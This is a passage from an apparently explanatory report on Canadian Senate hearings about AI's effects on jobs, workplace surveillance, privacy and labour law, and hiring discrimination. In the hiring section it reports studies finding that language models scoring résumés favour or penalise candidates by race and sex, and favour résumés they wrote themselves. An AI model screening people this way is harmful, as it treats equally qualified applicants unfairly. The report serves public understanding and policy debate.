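Wyonch told the same hearing that her research had found no statistically significant difference between men and women in Canada. She had combined the Labour Force Survey and the census with an American database of occupational skills. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that she measured susceptibility to automation in general. Self-driving trucks and warehouse robots threaten jobs that mostly men hold, whereas chatbots mostly threaten office work. Her results on education fit this explanation. She found that people with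 less education were more susceptible, while Mehdi and Morissette found that exposure to AI was higher among the more educated.

The ILO's gap is therefore the better guide for generative AI. Wyonch also found that Black and Indigenous Canadians are more likely than average to have jobs susceptible to automation. She thought this was probably due more to their generally worse employment outcomes than to the technology, and she did not consider any of the group differences large enough to justify targeted policies in advance.

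### From exposure to job loss

An office has four administrative assistants, each working 40 hours a week. AI tools cut the time their present work takes by a quarter, from 160 hours a week to 120. The employer can dismiss one assistant and have the other three do the same work. But if the office has a third more work to do, perhaps because cheaper service attracts more clients, it still needs all four. The exposure score is the same in both cases because it is based on a list of tasks, which doesn't include demand for the work.

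The result also depends on the cost of the tools, the work of checking their output, and whether the law requires a person to sign off. Some employers also find the software doesn't work well enough. Ryan mentioned municipal chatbots that gave residents wrong information.

Wyonch gave the example of the bank machine, which had existed for more than 50 years without eliminating tellers. The economist James Bessen has documented that the average urban branch in the United States went from about 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but that banks opened 43 per cent more urban branches because each had become cheaper to run. Wells replied that his own bank branch often had no tellers at all. Teller employment in the United States did eventually fall, as customers moved to online banking. The example is therefore good evidence that an exposed occupation can last for decades, but not that it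 will last permanently.

Austin agreed that past industrial revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed. But she worried that AI would compress a change that used to take 60 to 100 years into three to five.

### What the Canadian numbers show

Youth unemployment is the figure that seems to support Kwan most directly. In the Senate of Canada transcript of 4 May, Tracy Luca-Huger of Mentor Canada, a youth mentoring charity, cited a new study by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, showing that the rate rose from 10 per cent in 2022 to 13.8 per cent in 2025, the largest three-year increase on record outside a recession. Statistics Canada's monthly rate for people aged 15 to 24 reached 14.7 per cent in September 2025, the highest since 2010 apart from the pandemic years.

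The rise in youth unemployment is real and serious, but the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the effect of AI from that of other changes over the same period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Bank of Canada was raising its policy interest rate from 0.25 per cent in early 2022 to 5 per cent in July 2023. Canada's population grew by more than 3 per cent in 2023, its fastest growth since the 1950s, which left many more young people competing for the same jobs. American tariffs followed in 2025. The rate also includes teenagers looking for work in shops and restaurants, where a language model can do little of the job. The law professor Teresa Scassa, who mentioned the pandemic and the trade dispute alongside AI, was right to tell the senators that overlapping causes made the effects hard to predict.

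A better method is to compare occupations. A weak economy should hurt most kinds of work, so if AI is doing additional damage, occupations highly exposed to it should do worse than the rest. In the Senate of Canada transcript of 23 February, Samir Chhabra, the federal industry official, said Statistics Canada's results for 2022 to 2025 showed no clear evidence that more exposed jobs had suffered disproportionate declines. He added that evidence could still emerge, because professional use of AI was relatively new.

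This is the best Canadian evidence that the senators heard against a large overall effect. The comparison is imperfect because higher interest rates hit some exposed industries, such as technology, harder than others, and hiring in exposed public-sector jobs could hide losses elsewhere. It also reveals little about juniors unless the analyst separates workers by age. For example, if an occupation has 200 junior and 800 senior programmers, a 15 per cent fall in junior employment and a 4 per cent rise in senior employment would move the total from 1,000 to 1,002, hiding Daley's missing cohort.

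The business survey includes direct questions about AI. Wyonch explained that it represents all establishments with employees on Statistics Canada's business register, and that whoever Statistics Canada reaches at the business answers. About 12 per cent of businesses used AI, and roughly a tenth of those, or about 13 in every 1,000 businesses overall, reported a related increase or decrease in employment. This makes it very unlikely that AI caused a collapse in employment before mid-2025.

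But the survey relies on respondents to separate the effects of AI from those of the economy, and a manager may not know why head office froze hiring. The survey also counts a bank that cuts 2,000 positions as one business, the same as a bakery that cuts none. And a company can report no change in employment even if it would have hired five graduates without AI. Ryan pointed out that there were no comparable data on public-sector adoption, although hospitals already used many algorithms.

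Yaghi cited another Statistics Canada study, published that April, which found that businesses adopting AI were 17 per cent more productive, or a little over 5 per cent after accounting for costs. If AI caused a 17 per cent gain in output per worker, a firm with constant sales could manage with about 15 per cent fewer people. However, the firms that adopt AI first may be well-run ones that would have been more productive anyway.

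### Stronger designs from other countries

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), uses records on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP to look for the pattern that Daley described. It compares workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm. In the August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

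Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) studied résumés and job postings covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as adopting generative AI if it had advertised for staff to integrate it. Junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers, not because they dismissed more. Daley described something similar, a job that is never posted. However, firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

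The Danish evidence is more reassuring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after the tools arrived, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent through 2024. Their study mostly follows people who already had jobs, so it is weaker evidence about people who weren't hired.

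Canada's labour market differs from both countries', but these studies make it hard to dismiss the worry about juniors just because the national total is steady. Kwan called the losses permanent, which a few years of data can't establish. Laghaei's statement that AI had not yet reduced junior roles was also too strong. The Canadian figures support the narrower claim that no large overall effect had appeared by 2025. They largely predate the AI agents that Austin and Daley had in mind, which can carry out a whole task and check their own work. The committee's later verdict, that the net effect on jobs is inconclusive, is fair.

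### Data that would settle the dispute

Statistics Canada could do something similar to the American payroll study. It already links tax records of employers and employees, which show who joined and left each firm and how old they were. It would need to add when each firm began using AI and for what. It would also need workers' occupations, which aren't on tax slips but which it asked about in the May 2026 census.

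The most useful single figure would be the number of people under 25 hired into occupations exposed to AI at firms that use it, compared with the number at similar firms that don't. Statistics Canada's job vacancy survey records how much experience employers want, so it could show whether postings for beginners are disappearing faster than postings for experienced staff.

An economic recovery would be a good test of whether the weak economy explains low junior hiring, though it would take years. Vu told young people not to despair because the market would likely recover. If he is right, junior hiring in exposed occupations should pick up along with the rest. If junior hiring stays low at firms using AI after interest rates have fallen and other hiring has recovered, the weak economy is no longer a good explanation.

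Wyonch complained that Statistics Canada had only two data points on business adoption and that the survey's last edition was due in August 2026. The 2025 federal budget had set aside $25 million over six years for TechStat, a program to measure AI and other technologies. She urged the government to start the program as soon as possible.

### Retraining and income support

Vu thought existing programs could handle a modest disruption, and he named Employment Insurance (EI), the federal program that replaces part of the wages of people who lose their jobs. But EI is a poor fit for the harm that Daley predicted, because a claimant ordinarily needs between 420 and 700 hours of insured work in the past year, depending on local unemployment. A graduate who has never been hired has no hours, and one whose only job was twelve weeks in the summer, at 35 hours a week, has 420, which is enough only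 where unemployment is highest. In a related criticism, Forget said that EI is designed for a stable job followed by a clear spell of unemployment and works much less well for contingent work.

Nearly everyone favoured retraining, but several witnesses doubted that it would reach the people who needed it. Emmanuel Zangio, the policy analyst who appeared in February, said that federal programs rarely reached older displaced workers, low-income communities or people who lack confidence with computers. Some didn't know the programs existed. He recommended teaching people through libraries, community centres and newcomer agencies, with students and early-career workers as mentors. Ryan said that full-time permanent staff were more likely to get training than part-time and precarious workers, who may have several jobs, irregular shifts or children to look after. Even when a course is free, a parent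 who works evenings may lose wages by attending.

For young people, Laghaei wanted the government to extend the Student Work Placement Program, which subsidizes employers who take on students. This proposal addresses Daley's problem more directly than the others because it makes beginners cheaper to hire. But it could also subsidize placements employers would have offered anyway.

Luca-Huger proposed a national mentoring strategy. In her organization's research, young people with a formal mentor were more likely to be working or studying, but those who find mentors may already be better connected or more motivated. Mentoring also doesn't create openings at employers that have stopped hiring.

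Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, wanted training to come "before displacement, not after". Kwan similarly argued that the treaty protecting the right to work obliges the government to provide vocational guidance, and that this duty includes warning people how AI is changing the job market so they can plan early. The principle is sensible, but applying it requires predicting which jobs will go, and exposure scores can't do that. When asked what he told students about careers, Daley said he had no idea which jobs would be best in five or ten years and advised them to study something they loved.

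Forget supported a guaranteed livable basic income, which wouldn't depend on predictions. It would give people enough to live on whenever their earnings fell too low, so the government wouldn't have to decide whether AI, tariffs or a bad manager had caused a job loss. People could also retrain more than once without falling into crisis. In a 2011 analysis of a 1970s guaranteed-income experiment in Dauphin, Manitoba, she found that hospitalizations fell 8.5 per cent relative to a comparison group. That is encouraging evidence about health, but it doesn't show that displaced workers would use the money to learn a new occupation.

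The main objections to a basic income are its cost and the risk that some people would work less. Forget herself said it was "absolutely not" sufficient without better retraining, and she wanted a broader reform of how Canada taxes income and wealth. Daley also supported a basic income, but thought that people also need purpose, which many find in work. Forget replied that plenty of jobs provide an income but little meaning, and that people in those jobs find meaning elsewhere.

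## The hearings on surveillance and automated management at work

Software may now supervise workers who keep their jobs. Sarah Ryan of CUPE, the public employees' union, told the senators about new monitoring tools known as "bossware". According to the Senate of Canada transcript of 13 April, employers can use them to log keystrokes, listen to conversations and track employees' movements, emotions or attention. Other software can then assign tasks, set schedules, evaluate performance and trigger discipline.

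### From keystrokes to a warning

Monitoring usually starts with a small program on a work computer or phone. It records when the employee types or moves the mouse, which application is open and which websites she visits, and it may take a screenshot every few minutes. In call centres, software can transcribe calls and check them for required phrases or an irritated tone. Phones, vehicles, door badges and warehouse scanners show where the employee is.

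Most of these records are accurate about simple events, such as whether an employee pressed a key at 10:14. The conclusions that software draws from them are less reliable, and conclusions about emotion are the least reliable. Emotion-recognition programs compare a face or voice with examples that people have labelled "angry" or "engaged". But *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that angry people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating. The European Union has banned software that infers emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Canada has no equivalent ban.

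To produce a score, the software converts each record to a common scale and adds them up using weights that the employer or vendor chose. Suppose a call-centre agent takes notes by hand, so the program treats much of her listening time as idle. Her results for one day are:

| Measure | Result out of 100 | Weight | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time active at the keyboard | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Calls handled, as a share of the target | 90 | 30% | 27 |
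| Tone of voice | 80 | 20% | 16 |

Her score is 73. If the employer has set the minimum at 75, she fails. But if it had given calls a weight of 60 per cent and keyboard time 20 per cent, the same day's work would have earned her 82. Whether she passes depends on somebody's opinion about what matters in the job, even though the score looks like a measurement.

The employer also decides the consequences of a low score. The program might send an automatic warning after three low scores in a month and recommend dismissal after three warnings. It might also let high scorers choose their shifts first. If the agent earns $20 an hour and her hours fall from 35 to 25 a week as a result, she loses $200 a week even though no one has formally disciplined her.

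University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa worried about AI agents that carry out these steps themselves. In the Senate transcript of 20 April, she gives the example of an agent that reprimands an employee for underperformance without considering that her child is sick. A human supervisor might not consider it either, but the employee could at least tell him.

Many employers promise that a person will review important decisions. Katie Szilagyi, a law professor at the University of Manitoba, doubted that this was much protection. She said in the Senate of Canada transcript of 4 May that decades of research show that people who supervise automated systems trust them too much, missing errors and accepting wrong recommendations. A manager who spends three minutes on each of 40 recommended warnings will need two hours, and probably still won't discover that one of the employees takes notes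 by hand.

### CUPE's demands

Ryan said that employers are more likely to monitor workers who are young, have low incomes, have disabilities, or are Black or racialized. She didn't name a study, but the claim is plausible, since call centres and warehouses are easier to monitor than law firms. Szilagyi said that organizations typically introduce automated systems in general first where people are less likely to insist on their rights, then extend them to everyone else.

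CUPE wants a law that prohibits employers from making significant decisions about workers "based on or supported by" the output of algorithmic management systems. Ryan gave hiring, promotion, discipline, wages and dismissal as examples. The union also wants employers to disclose information about the systems' training data and algorithms, and to audit the systems for bias before using them.

The words "supported by" make this proposal very broad. They would prevent a manager from relying on the agent's score even if he also listened to her calls and talked to her. Depending on how the law defined an algorithmic management system, they might also cover a simple report of how many calls each agent answered. CUPE's online summary of its demands describes a ban on using these systems "to make" significant decisions. An employer could more easily get around that wording by having a manager approve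 each decision. Szilagyi's evidence is a good reason to prefer the broader wording, but a legislature would need to exempt ordinary records such as timesheets.

David Lie, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, gave some support to restricting how employers use these systems. He told the senators that nobody can yet explain the decisions of the most complex AI models, and that constraining their use was better than trying to explain them. Szilagyi likewise thought a legal right to an explanation would be "a little bit hollow" for systems of this kind. Their objection doesn't apply to the call-centre score, which is a weighted sum that anyone could check with a calculator if they had the weights. The vendor keeps the weights secret, but a law could make the vendor disclose them.

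### The employers' case

The senators heard little from employers about monitoring. Rosalie Wyonch of the C.D. Howe Institute came closest to making their case, although she was talking about AI in general. She cautioned against additional barriers to adoption and experimentation, because broad use of AI could raise productivity and living standards. She accepted that Canada needed rules for the large risks but wanted them kept minimal. Shelby Austin, the software executive, also wanted rules that were proportionate to risk and aimed at concrete harms such as fraud.

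Donald Killorn, who runs the Prince Edward Island Federation of Agriculture, said a person can manage perhaps eight people directly, which is why companies have layers of managers. On that ratio, a company with 512 front-line workers needs 64 supervisors, eight managers above them and a chief executive. Killorn expected AI to collect and analyse the company's data so that the chief executive could manage all the workers directly. The savings would be large, but the chief executive wouldn't know about workers' personal circumstances, such as a sick child.

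Safety and security are stronger arguments because monitoring can protect other people, including other workers. Federal rules require most truck drivers who cross provincial borders to use electronic logging devices, which record their driving hours and make it harder for a tired driver or his employer to falsify them. In *Eastmond v. Canadian Pacific Railway* (2004), the railway argued that cameras at a Toronto rail yard would deter theft and vandalism and make staff safer. The Federal Court accepted this, partly because the railway looked at the recordings only after an incident. The same argument wouldn't justify watching the recordings all day to see who was working slowly.

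### What monitoring does to stress and output

Canada has no regular official count of workers monitored by their employers. Statistics Canada found that about 12 per cent of businesses use AI, but that figure is a poor guide to monitoring because keystroke logging and location tracking don't require AI. Ontario requires many employers to write a monitoring policy but not to file it with the government, so the province can't use these policies to count monitored workers. CUPE's *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026), a March brief to a separate AI study by the Senate's social affairs committee, has a section on the data needed to understand AI's risks at work.

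The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for a 2025 study, *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*. It found that 90 per cent of American firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. This definition is broad, so the figures don't mean that 90 per cent of American firms log keystrokes. The survey didn't include Canada. Canadian firms may well resemble American ones, but the gap between the United States and Japan shows the risk of applying another country's figure to Canada.

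The Canadian evidence on stress is better. *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move* (Paul Glavin, Alex Bierman and Scott Schieman, 2024) analysed a national survey of 3,508 Canadian workers. Those who felt more closely watched reported more job pressure, less autonomy and more violations of their privacy, all of which were associated with greater psychological distress and lower job satisfaction. This fits Ryan's statement that invasive monitoring intensifies work and harms workers' well-being, and Scassa's that heavy surveillance in call centres increases stress and anxiety. But the survey measured how closely people felt they were watched, and workers who are already distressed may notice monitoring more.

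Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 samples of people in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring*. They found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, so monitoring would account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people. The correlation with performance was practically zero, at −0.01. Monitored people were slightly more likely to break rules or work against their employer's interests.

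These averages cover very different kinds of monitoring, some of which do benefit employers. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by individual servers. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, apparently because the servers put more effort into selling. The software checked existing sales records for a specific kind of misconduct. There is much less evidence that logging keystrokes raises productivity in general. Monitoring does increase stress, as CUPE said, but the average effect is small.

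### Privacy law at work

At banks and other federally regulated employers, the federal privacy law PIPEDA applies to monitoring. Even where these employers don't need workers' consent, they must have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In the *Eastmond* case, the court asked four questions that judges and the federal Privacy Commissioner have used since:

- Is the monitoring necessary to meet a specific need?
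- Is it likely to meet that need?
- Is the loss of privacy proportionate to the benefit?
- Could the employer achieve the same result in a less intrusive way?

Keyboard tracking is hard to justify on the last two questions if the employer already knows how many calls each agent handles. Scassa added that Canada's privacy commissioners are beginning to treat an inference about a person as a new collection of personal information. If that view prevails, an employer that lawfully records a call for training would need a separate justification for using the recording to infer the agent's mood from her voice.

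Witnesses also criticized PIPEDA's weak enforcement. Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, told the senators that the law "lacks teeth", and Scassa said large American platform companies had not responded to privacy commissioners' recommendations or had given answers that were almost insulting.

Stronger consent rules might not help. Senator David Arnot asked Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of Windsor, whether consent was still a meaningful foundation for privacy. She thought individual consent would become increasingly frail, partly because software can draw conclusions about a person from data about similar people. Workers who need their jobs also can't easily refuse. Thomasen preferred to strengthen general protections for workers, especially in the gig economy, whichever technology the employer uses.

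Most workers depend on provincial law. Since October 2022, Ontario employers with 25 or more employees have had to have a written policy on electronic monitoring. The policy must disclose whether they monitor employees and, if so, how, in what circumstances and for what purposes. The law explicitly leaves employers free to use the information as they like, and employees can complain to the labour ministry only if they don't receive a copy of the policy on time. An employer that accurately describes its keystroke logging therefore complies with the law, however intrusive the logging is.

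Since July 2025, Ontario has required platforms to tell app-based drivers and couriers how performance ratings work and what a low rating can lead to. A platform that removes a worker must also give written reasons, which the province's ordinary employees have no right to. It must usually give two weeks' notice if the removal lasts 24 hours or more. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the senators that algorithmic management often makes it easier to exploit gig workers who are already vulnerable.

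Quebec has the strongest general rule. Its private-sector privacy law covers employees and limits employers to the personal information they need. It also requires companies that use technology to profile people to tell them so, and its definition of profiling includes analysing work performance. Employees have a right to the reasons for a fully automated decision and can present their case to a staff member with the power to review it. British Columbia and Alberta also have privacy laws that cover private-sector employees, and their commissioners can issue binding orders.

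### One worker, two employers

Suppose the call-centre agent with the score of 73 has worked at a Toronto bank for three years, has no union, and gets a written warning from the bank. Under PIPEDA she can ask for the personal information the bank holds about her, and the bank normally has 30 days to reply. She should receive her keyboard records and scores, but the bank may withhold confidential commercial information, which could include the vendor's weights.

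She can also complain to the Privacy Commissioner that the monitoring was excessive and, once the commissioner has reported, ask the Federal Court for an order and damages. This process could take years, and it deals with how the bank used her information, not whether she deserved the warning. Federal labour law gives her no general right to appeal a warning.

She has stronger legal protection if the bank dismisses her. Under the Canada Labour Code, non-union employees below the level of manager can challenge an unjust dismissal once they have worked for an employer for a year. She has 90 days to complain, and she can demand written reasons, which the bank must provide within 15 days. If the complaint isn't settled, the Canada Industrial Relations Board can decide it and order the bank to compensate her or give her the job back. The bank has to justify the dismissal, so it would need to show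 that the score measured her work fairly and that she had a real chance to improve.

Now suppose she does the same job, with the same software, for a supermarket chain in Toronto. She is entitled to a copy of its monitoring policy but has no general right to see her scores, because PIPEDA doesn't cover her and Ontario has no equivalent law for private-sector employees. The chain can usually dismiss her without proving she did anything wrong, provided it gives her notice or pay instead. The statutory minimum after three years is three weeks. A court may award more, but it won't normally give her the job back.

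She could also sue for invasion of privacy. In *Jones v. Tsige* (2012), Ontario's Court of Appeal awarded $10,000 to a woman after a bank employee looked at her banking records at least 174 times for personal reasons. But she would have to prove that the intrusion was highly offensive and had no lawful justification, which is hard when an employer announced its monitoring in advance.

| | Bank in Toronto | Supermarket chain in Toronto | Supermarket chain in Montreal |
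| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can she see her scores? | Yes, with exceptions | No general right | Yes, with exceptions |
| Who hears a complaint about the monitoring? | Privacy Commissioner, who can only recommend | Labour ministry, only if she gets no copy of the policy | Quebec's privacy commission, which can issue orders |
| Can she contest the warning? | No general right | No general right | She can ask for a review if software alone decided |
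| Can she get her job back? | Yes, if the dismissal was unjust | Rarely | Yes, if there was no good and sufficient cause |

In all three jobs, she can also complain of discrimination if she takes notes by hand because of a disability, such as a wrist condition that makes typing painful. The employer may then have to change how it scores her. She has no such claim if she writes by hand only because it helps her think.

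### Arbitration and bargaining

The roughly 30 per cent of Canadian employees with union coverage are in a much better position. Their employers ordinarily need just cause to discipline them. A union can challenge even a written warning before an arbitrator, a private judge whom the two sides usually choose together. The arbitrator can order the employer to produce documents, remove the warning from the employee's file or reinstate a dismissed employee with back pay.

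A union can also challenge the monitoring policy itself. Arbitrators have long required rules that an employer imposes on its own to be reasonable, and they weigh the employer's need against the employees' privacy. In *Irving Pulp & Paper* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a decision to strike down random alcohol tests at a New Brunswick paper mill. The mill was dangerous, but eight alcohol-related incidents in 15 years weren't enough to justify testing employees who weren't under suspicion. A union could similarly argue that an employer needs evidence of a real problem before it tracks everyone's keystrokes.

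Some public employees can rely on the Charter too. In a 2024 case involving the York Region school board, the Supreme Court ruled that the Charter protects Ontario public school teachers from unreasonable searches by their employer. A principal had photographed two teachers' private online log, and the board had reprimanded them for what they wrote.

Ryan warned that arbitration may not work as well for algorithms. She said arbitrators were telling CUPE's lawyers that they didn't really know how to handle a decision by a proprietary, off-the-shelf tool. This is a serious problem when the union has to prove something, for example that a promotion system discriminates. It should matter less in discipline cases, where the employer has to prove its case. If a vendor won't reveal how it calculated the score of 73, the arbitrator can refuse to give the score any weight.

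Several witnesses wanted workers to have a say before an employer installs the software. According to the Senate of Canada transcript of 27 April, Nolan asked governments to consult workers and unions when making policy on algorithmic management. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, said that no worker should have to "negotiate alone with a black box" and proposed a right to know when AI affects scheduling or promotion and to contest the result. Tang wanted successful appeals to lead to corrections, compensation or the system's retirement.

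Tang's example of consultation was a Taiwanese assembly of 447 randomly chosen citizens, who discussed fraudulent online advertising in groups of ten. The government adopted ideas that more than 85 per cent of the participants supported, and Tang said that ads impersonating people fell by more than 90 per cent in 2025. This is encouraging for public policy, but employees deliberating about bossware would have less power than those citizens, since an employer can hear their views and still install it.

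The federal Canada Labour Code already gives unions some leverage. An employer with a collective agreement must generally give 120 days' notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a significant number of employees. The union can then ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board for permission to bargain over the effects, and the employer may have to delay the change. Introducing software that scores and disciplines workers across a whole call centre arguably qualifies. Ontario law has no equivalent, so unions there have to negotiate similar terms into their collective agreements.

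The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which complains that employers often introduce technology without consulting workers, has published a guide to bargaining over AI. The Public Service Alliance of Canada, which represents many federal employees, has proposed a national joint committee to review AI's risks to psychological health, safety and privacy. It also wants training to be mandatory and the government to build its own expertise before turning to outside technology companies. The alliance says it doesn't oppose technology that people meaningfully oversee.

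A joint committee could catch a badly chosen weight before anyone receives a warning because of it, but only if it can see how the software calculates scores. A union would therefore benefit from negotiating a clause that bars the employer from buying any system whose vendor refuses to disclose the calculation.

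## The hearings on discrimination, public services and education

A rejected job applicant may never find out that a program ranked her low, or that she would have done better with a different postal code, whereas a call-centre agent who gets an automatic warning at least knows that software is scoring her. In the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (2026) transcript of 20 April, the legal scholar Martin Kwan warned that members of vulnerable groups may not know that their applications have faced bias.

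Lawyers use the term algorithmic discrimination for worse treatment of a legally protected group that results from an automated decision system. Sarah Ryan of CUPE said that nearly 90 per cent of companies worldwide use some form of AI to screen candidates (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, 2026, transcript of 13 April). Her figure is hard to reconcile with the 12 per cent of Canadian businesses that reported using AI for any purpose, so it probably describes large employers, though these receive a great many of the applications.

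### How software discriminates without knowing race or sex

An employer that wants software to rank applicants often starts with its own records. It marks which past applicants its managers hired or rated highly, and the program finds the details that best predict those results. If the managers favoured men, details more common on men's résumés will predict success. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built and then abandoned an experimental tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

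Biased hiring software can favour a group that isn't usually favoured. Jahanzaib Ansari, who runs Knockri, a Canadian company that sells hiring software, gives an example in the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (2026) transcript of 27 April. He says that if a firm's best technical staff were South Asian men, a program trained only on their records would assess white women badly.

Deleting race and sex from the records doesn't solve this, because other details can stand in for them. Katie Szilagyi of the University of Manitoba called this a "proxy data problem" (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, 2026, transcript of 4 May). Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The program has no data on group membership, but it favours neighbourhoods where many of the bank's long-serving staff live. It selects 36 per cent of the applicants from those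 neighbourhoods and 12 per cent of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants from favoured neighbourhoods | 450 | 100 |
| Selected, at 36% | 162 | 36 |
| Applicants from elsewhere | 150 | 300 |
| Selected, at 12% | 18 | 36 |
| Total selected | 180 of 600 (30%) | 72 of 400 (18%) |

The program treats applicants from the same neighbourhood identically, whatever their group. The whole gap arises because three-quarters of group A live in the favoured neighbourhoods and only a quarter of group B do. If the bank deletes the postal code, the program may still reproduce part of the gap by using the name of an applicant's high school. A real system might use hundreds of such details, each a weak clue, so finding the ones that stand in for group membership is much harder than reading a table.

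A program can also be accurate on average but wrong much more often about some people. Kristen Thomasen of the University of Windsor cited *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Thomasen described this as misogynoir, hostility toward Black women that combines racism and sexism.

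Thomasen suspected that many developers had since improved their training data but said misidentifications continued. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found a similar pattern in 2025 when it tested face-matching software that police were using. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women, a difference that a test looking only at race would have missed.

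A system that makes errors at the same rate for everyone can still harm some people more than others. Thomasen pointed out that people whom the police scan more often will experience more of the mistakes. If a system makes one false match in every 1,000 scans, someone it scans ten times a year has about a 1 per cent chance of a false match that year, while someone it scans 200 times has about an 18 per cent chance.

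The same kind of error can affect people with disabilities. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She alleged that an automated video interview had assessed her unfairly, and that the feedback told her to practise "active listening". Intuit and HireVue, the vendor, deny the allegations.

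### Software compared with human recruiters

About 12 years ago, Ansari applied for jobs under his own first name and did not hear back from many employers. He then tried Jason, Jordan and Jacob, and had a job within six weeks. Philip Oreopoulos found the same problem in *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* (2011), after sending thousands of invented résumés to employers, mostly in the Toronto area. Résumés with English names got roughly 40 per cent more interview requests than similar ones with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names. Hiring software therefore has to be compared with recruiters who are themselves biased.

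Rosalie Wyonch of the C.D. Howe Institute thought the software compared favourably with people. She cited a working paper that tested major AI models on 12,000 real American job advertisements. Google's Gemini was neutral between Black and white candidates, while ChatGPT, Grok and Llama favoured Black candidates. She said that all of them did at least as well as people, and that Canada shouldn't "make perfect the enemy of good".

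Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias varies. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by having them score about 361,000 randomized résumés. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, but Black men scored lower, and the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details about an employer made models favour Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent.

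A bias in favour of Black candidates is still a legal problem. The Canadian Human Rights Act protects white applicants too, although it lets employers adopt programs designed to reduce a group's disadvantage. An accidental preference that may reverse with the next software update is not such a program. Wyonch said that results differ between models and will change with updates, so businesses have to keep checking.

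David Lie, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, made a better argument for software, which is that employers can test it. They can submit the same application many times, change one word and see whether the answer changes. No human recruiter would agree to this. But it helps only if someone runs the tests, and outsiders usually can't.

Ansari called his own product very low-risk because a person always reviews its recommendations, but human review is weak reassurance. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When AI recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants went along with the bias in up to 90 per cent of cases.

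Knockri's other safeguards sound better. Ansari said the company doesn't train its software on an employer's past hiring. He said it starts with definitions of skills such as collaboration, has people from varied backgrounds score candidates as a check, and can trace how the software reached each decision. He described a Black woman who had waited five years for a promotion and won one after her employer began using Knockri. This is encouraging, but Ansari sells the product and gave the senators no selection rates by group.

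Szilagyi raised a newer problem, that chatbots rate résumés more highly when they wrote them. In *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Canadian law does not treat not having used ChatGPT as a ground of discrimination, but age, disability and income affect who can use these tools well. Senator Nancy Karetak-Lindell of Nunavut asked whether the better versions available to paying users were already creating inequality. Thomasen agreed that they were, though she thought AI's wider effects on jobs and training would create more.

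### How large a gap is too large

The bank in the example selected 30 per cent of group A and 18 per cent of group B, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's was 0.6. Under guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. To reach 0.8, the bank would have had to select 96 people from group B instead of 72.

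The four-fifths rule is easy to apply but ignores the number of applicants. An employer that picks three of ten people from one group and two of eleven from another also has a ratio of about 0.6, but picking one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.9. At the bank, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 50,000 times.

Canadian law has no fixed ratio. A tribunal asks whether a practice disadvantages a protected group and whether the employer can justify it. In the *Meiorin* case (1999), British Columbia had introduced a running test for forest firefighters. On their first attempt, 65 to 70 per cent of men passed, but only 35 per cent of women did. Tawney Meiorin, who had been doing the job satisfactorily, missed the required time by 49.4 seconds and lost her position. The Supreme Court found that the province hadn't shown that firefighters needed that level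 of aerobic fitness to work safely, and she got her job back.

A Canadian employer therefore can't assume that a ratio of 0.85 is legal or that a ratio of 0.6 is illegal. This is fairer than a mechanical rule, but it gives employers no number to aim for when they test a program.

### A complaint under the Canadian Human Rights Act

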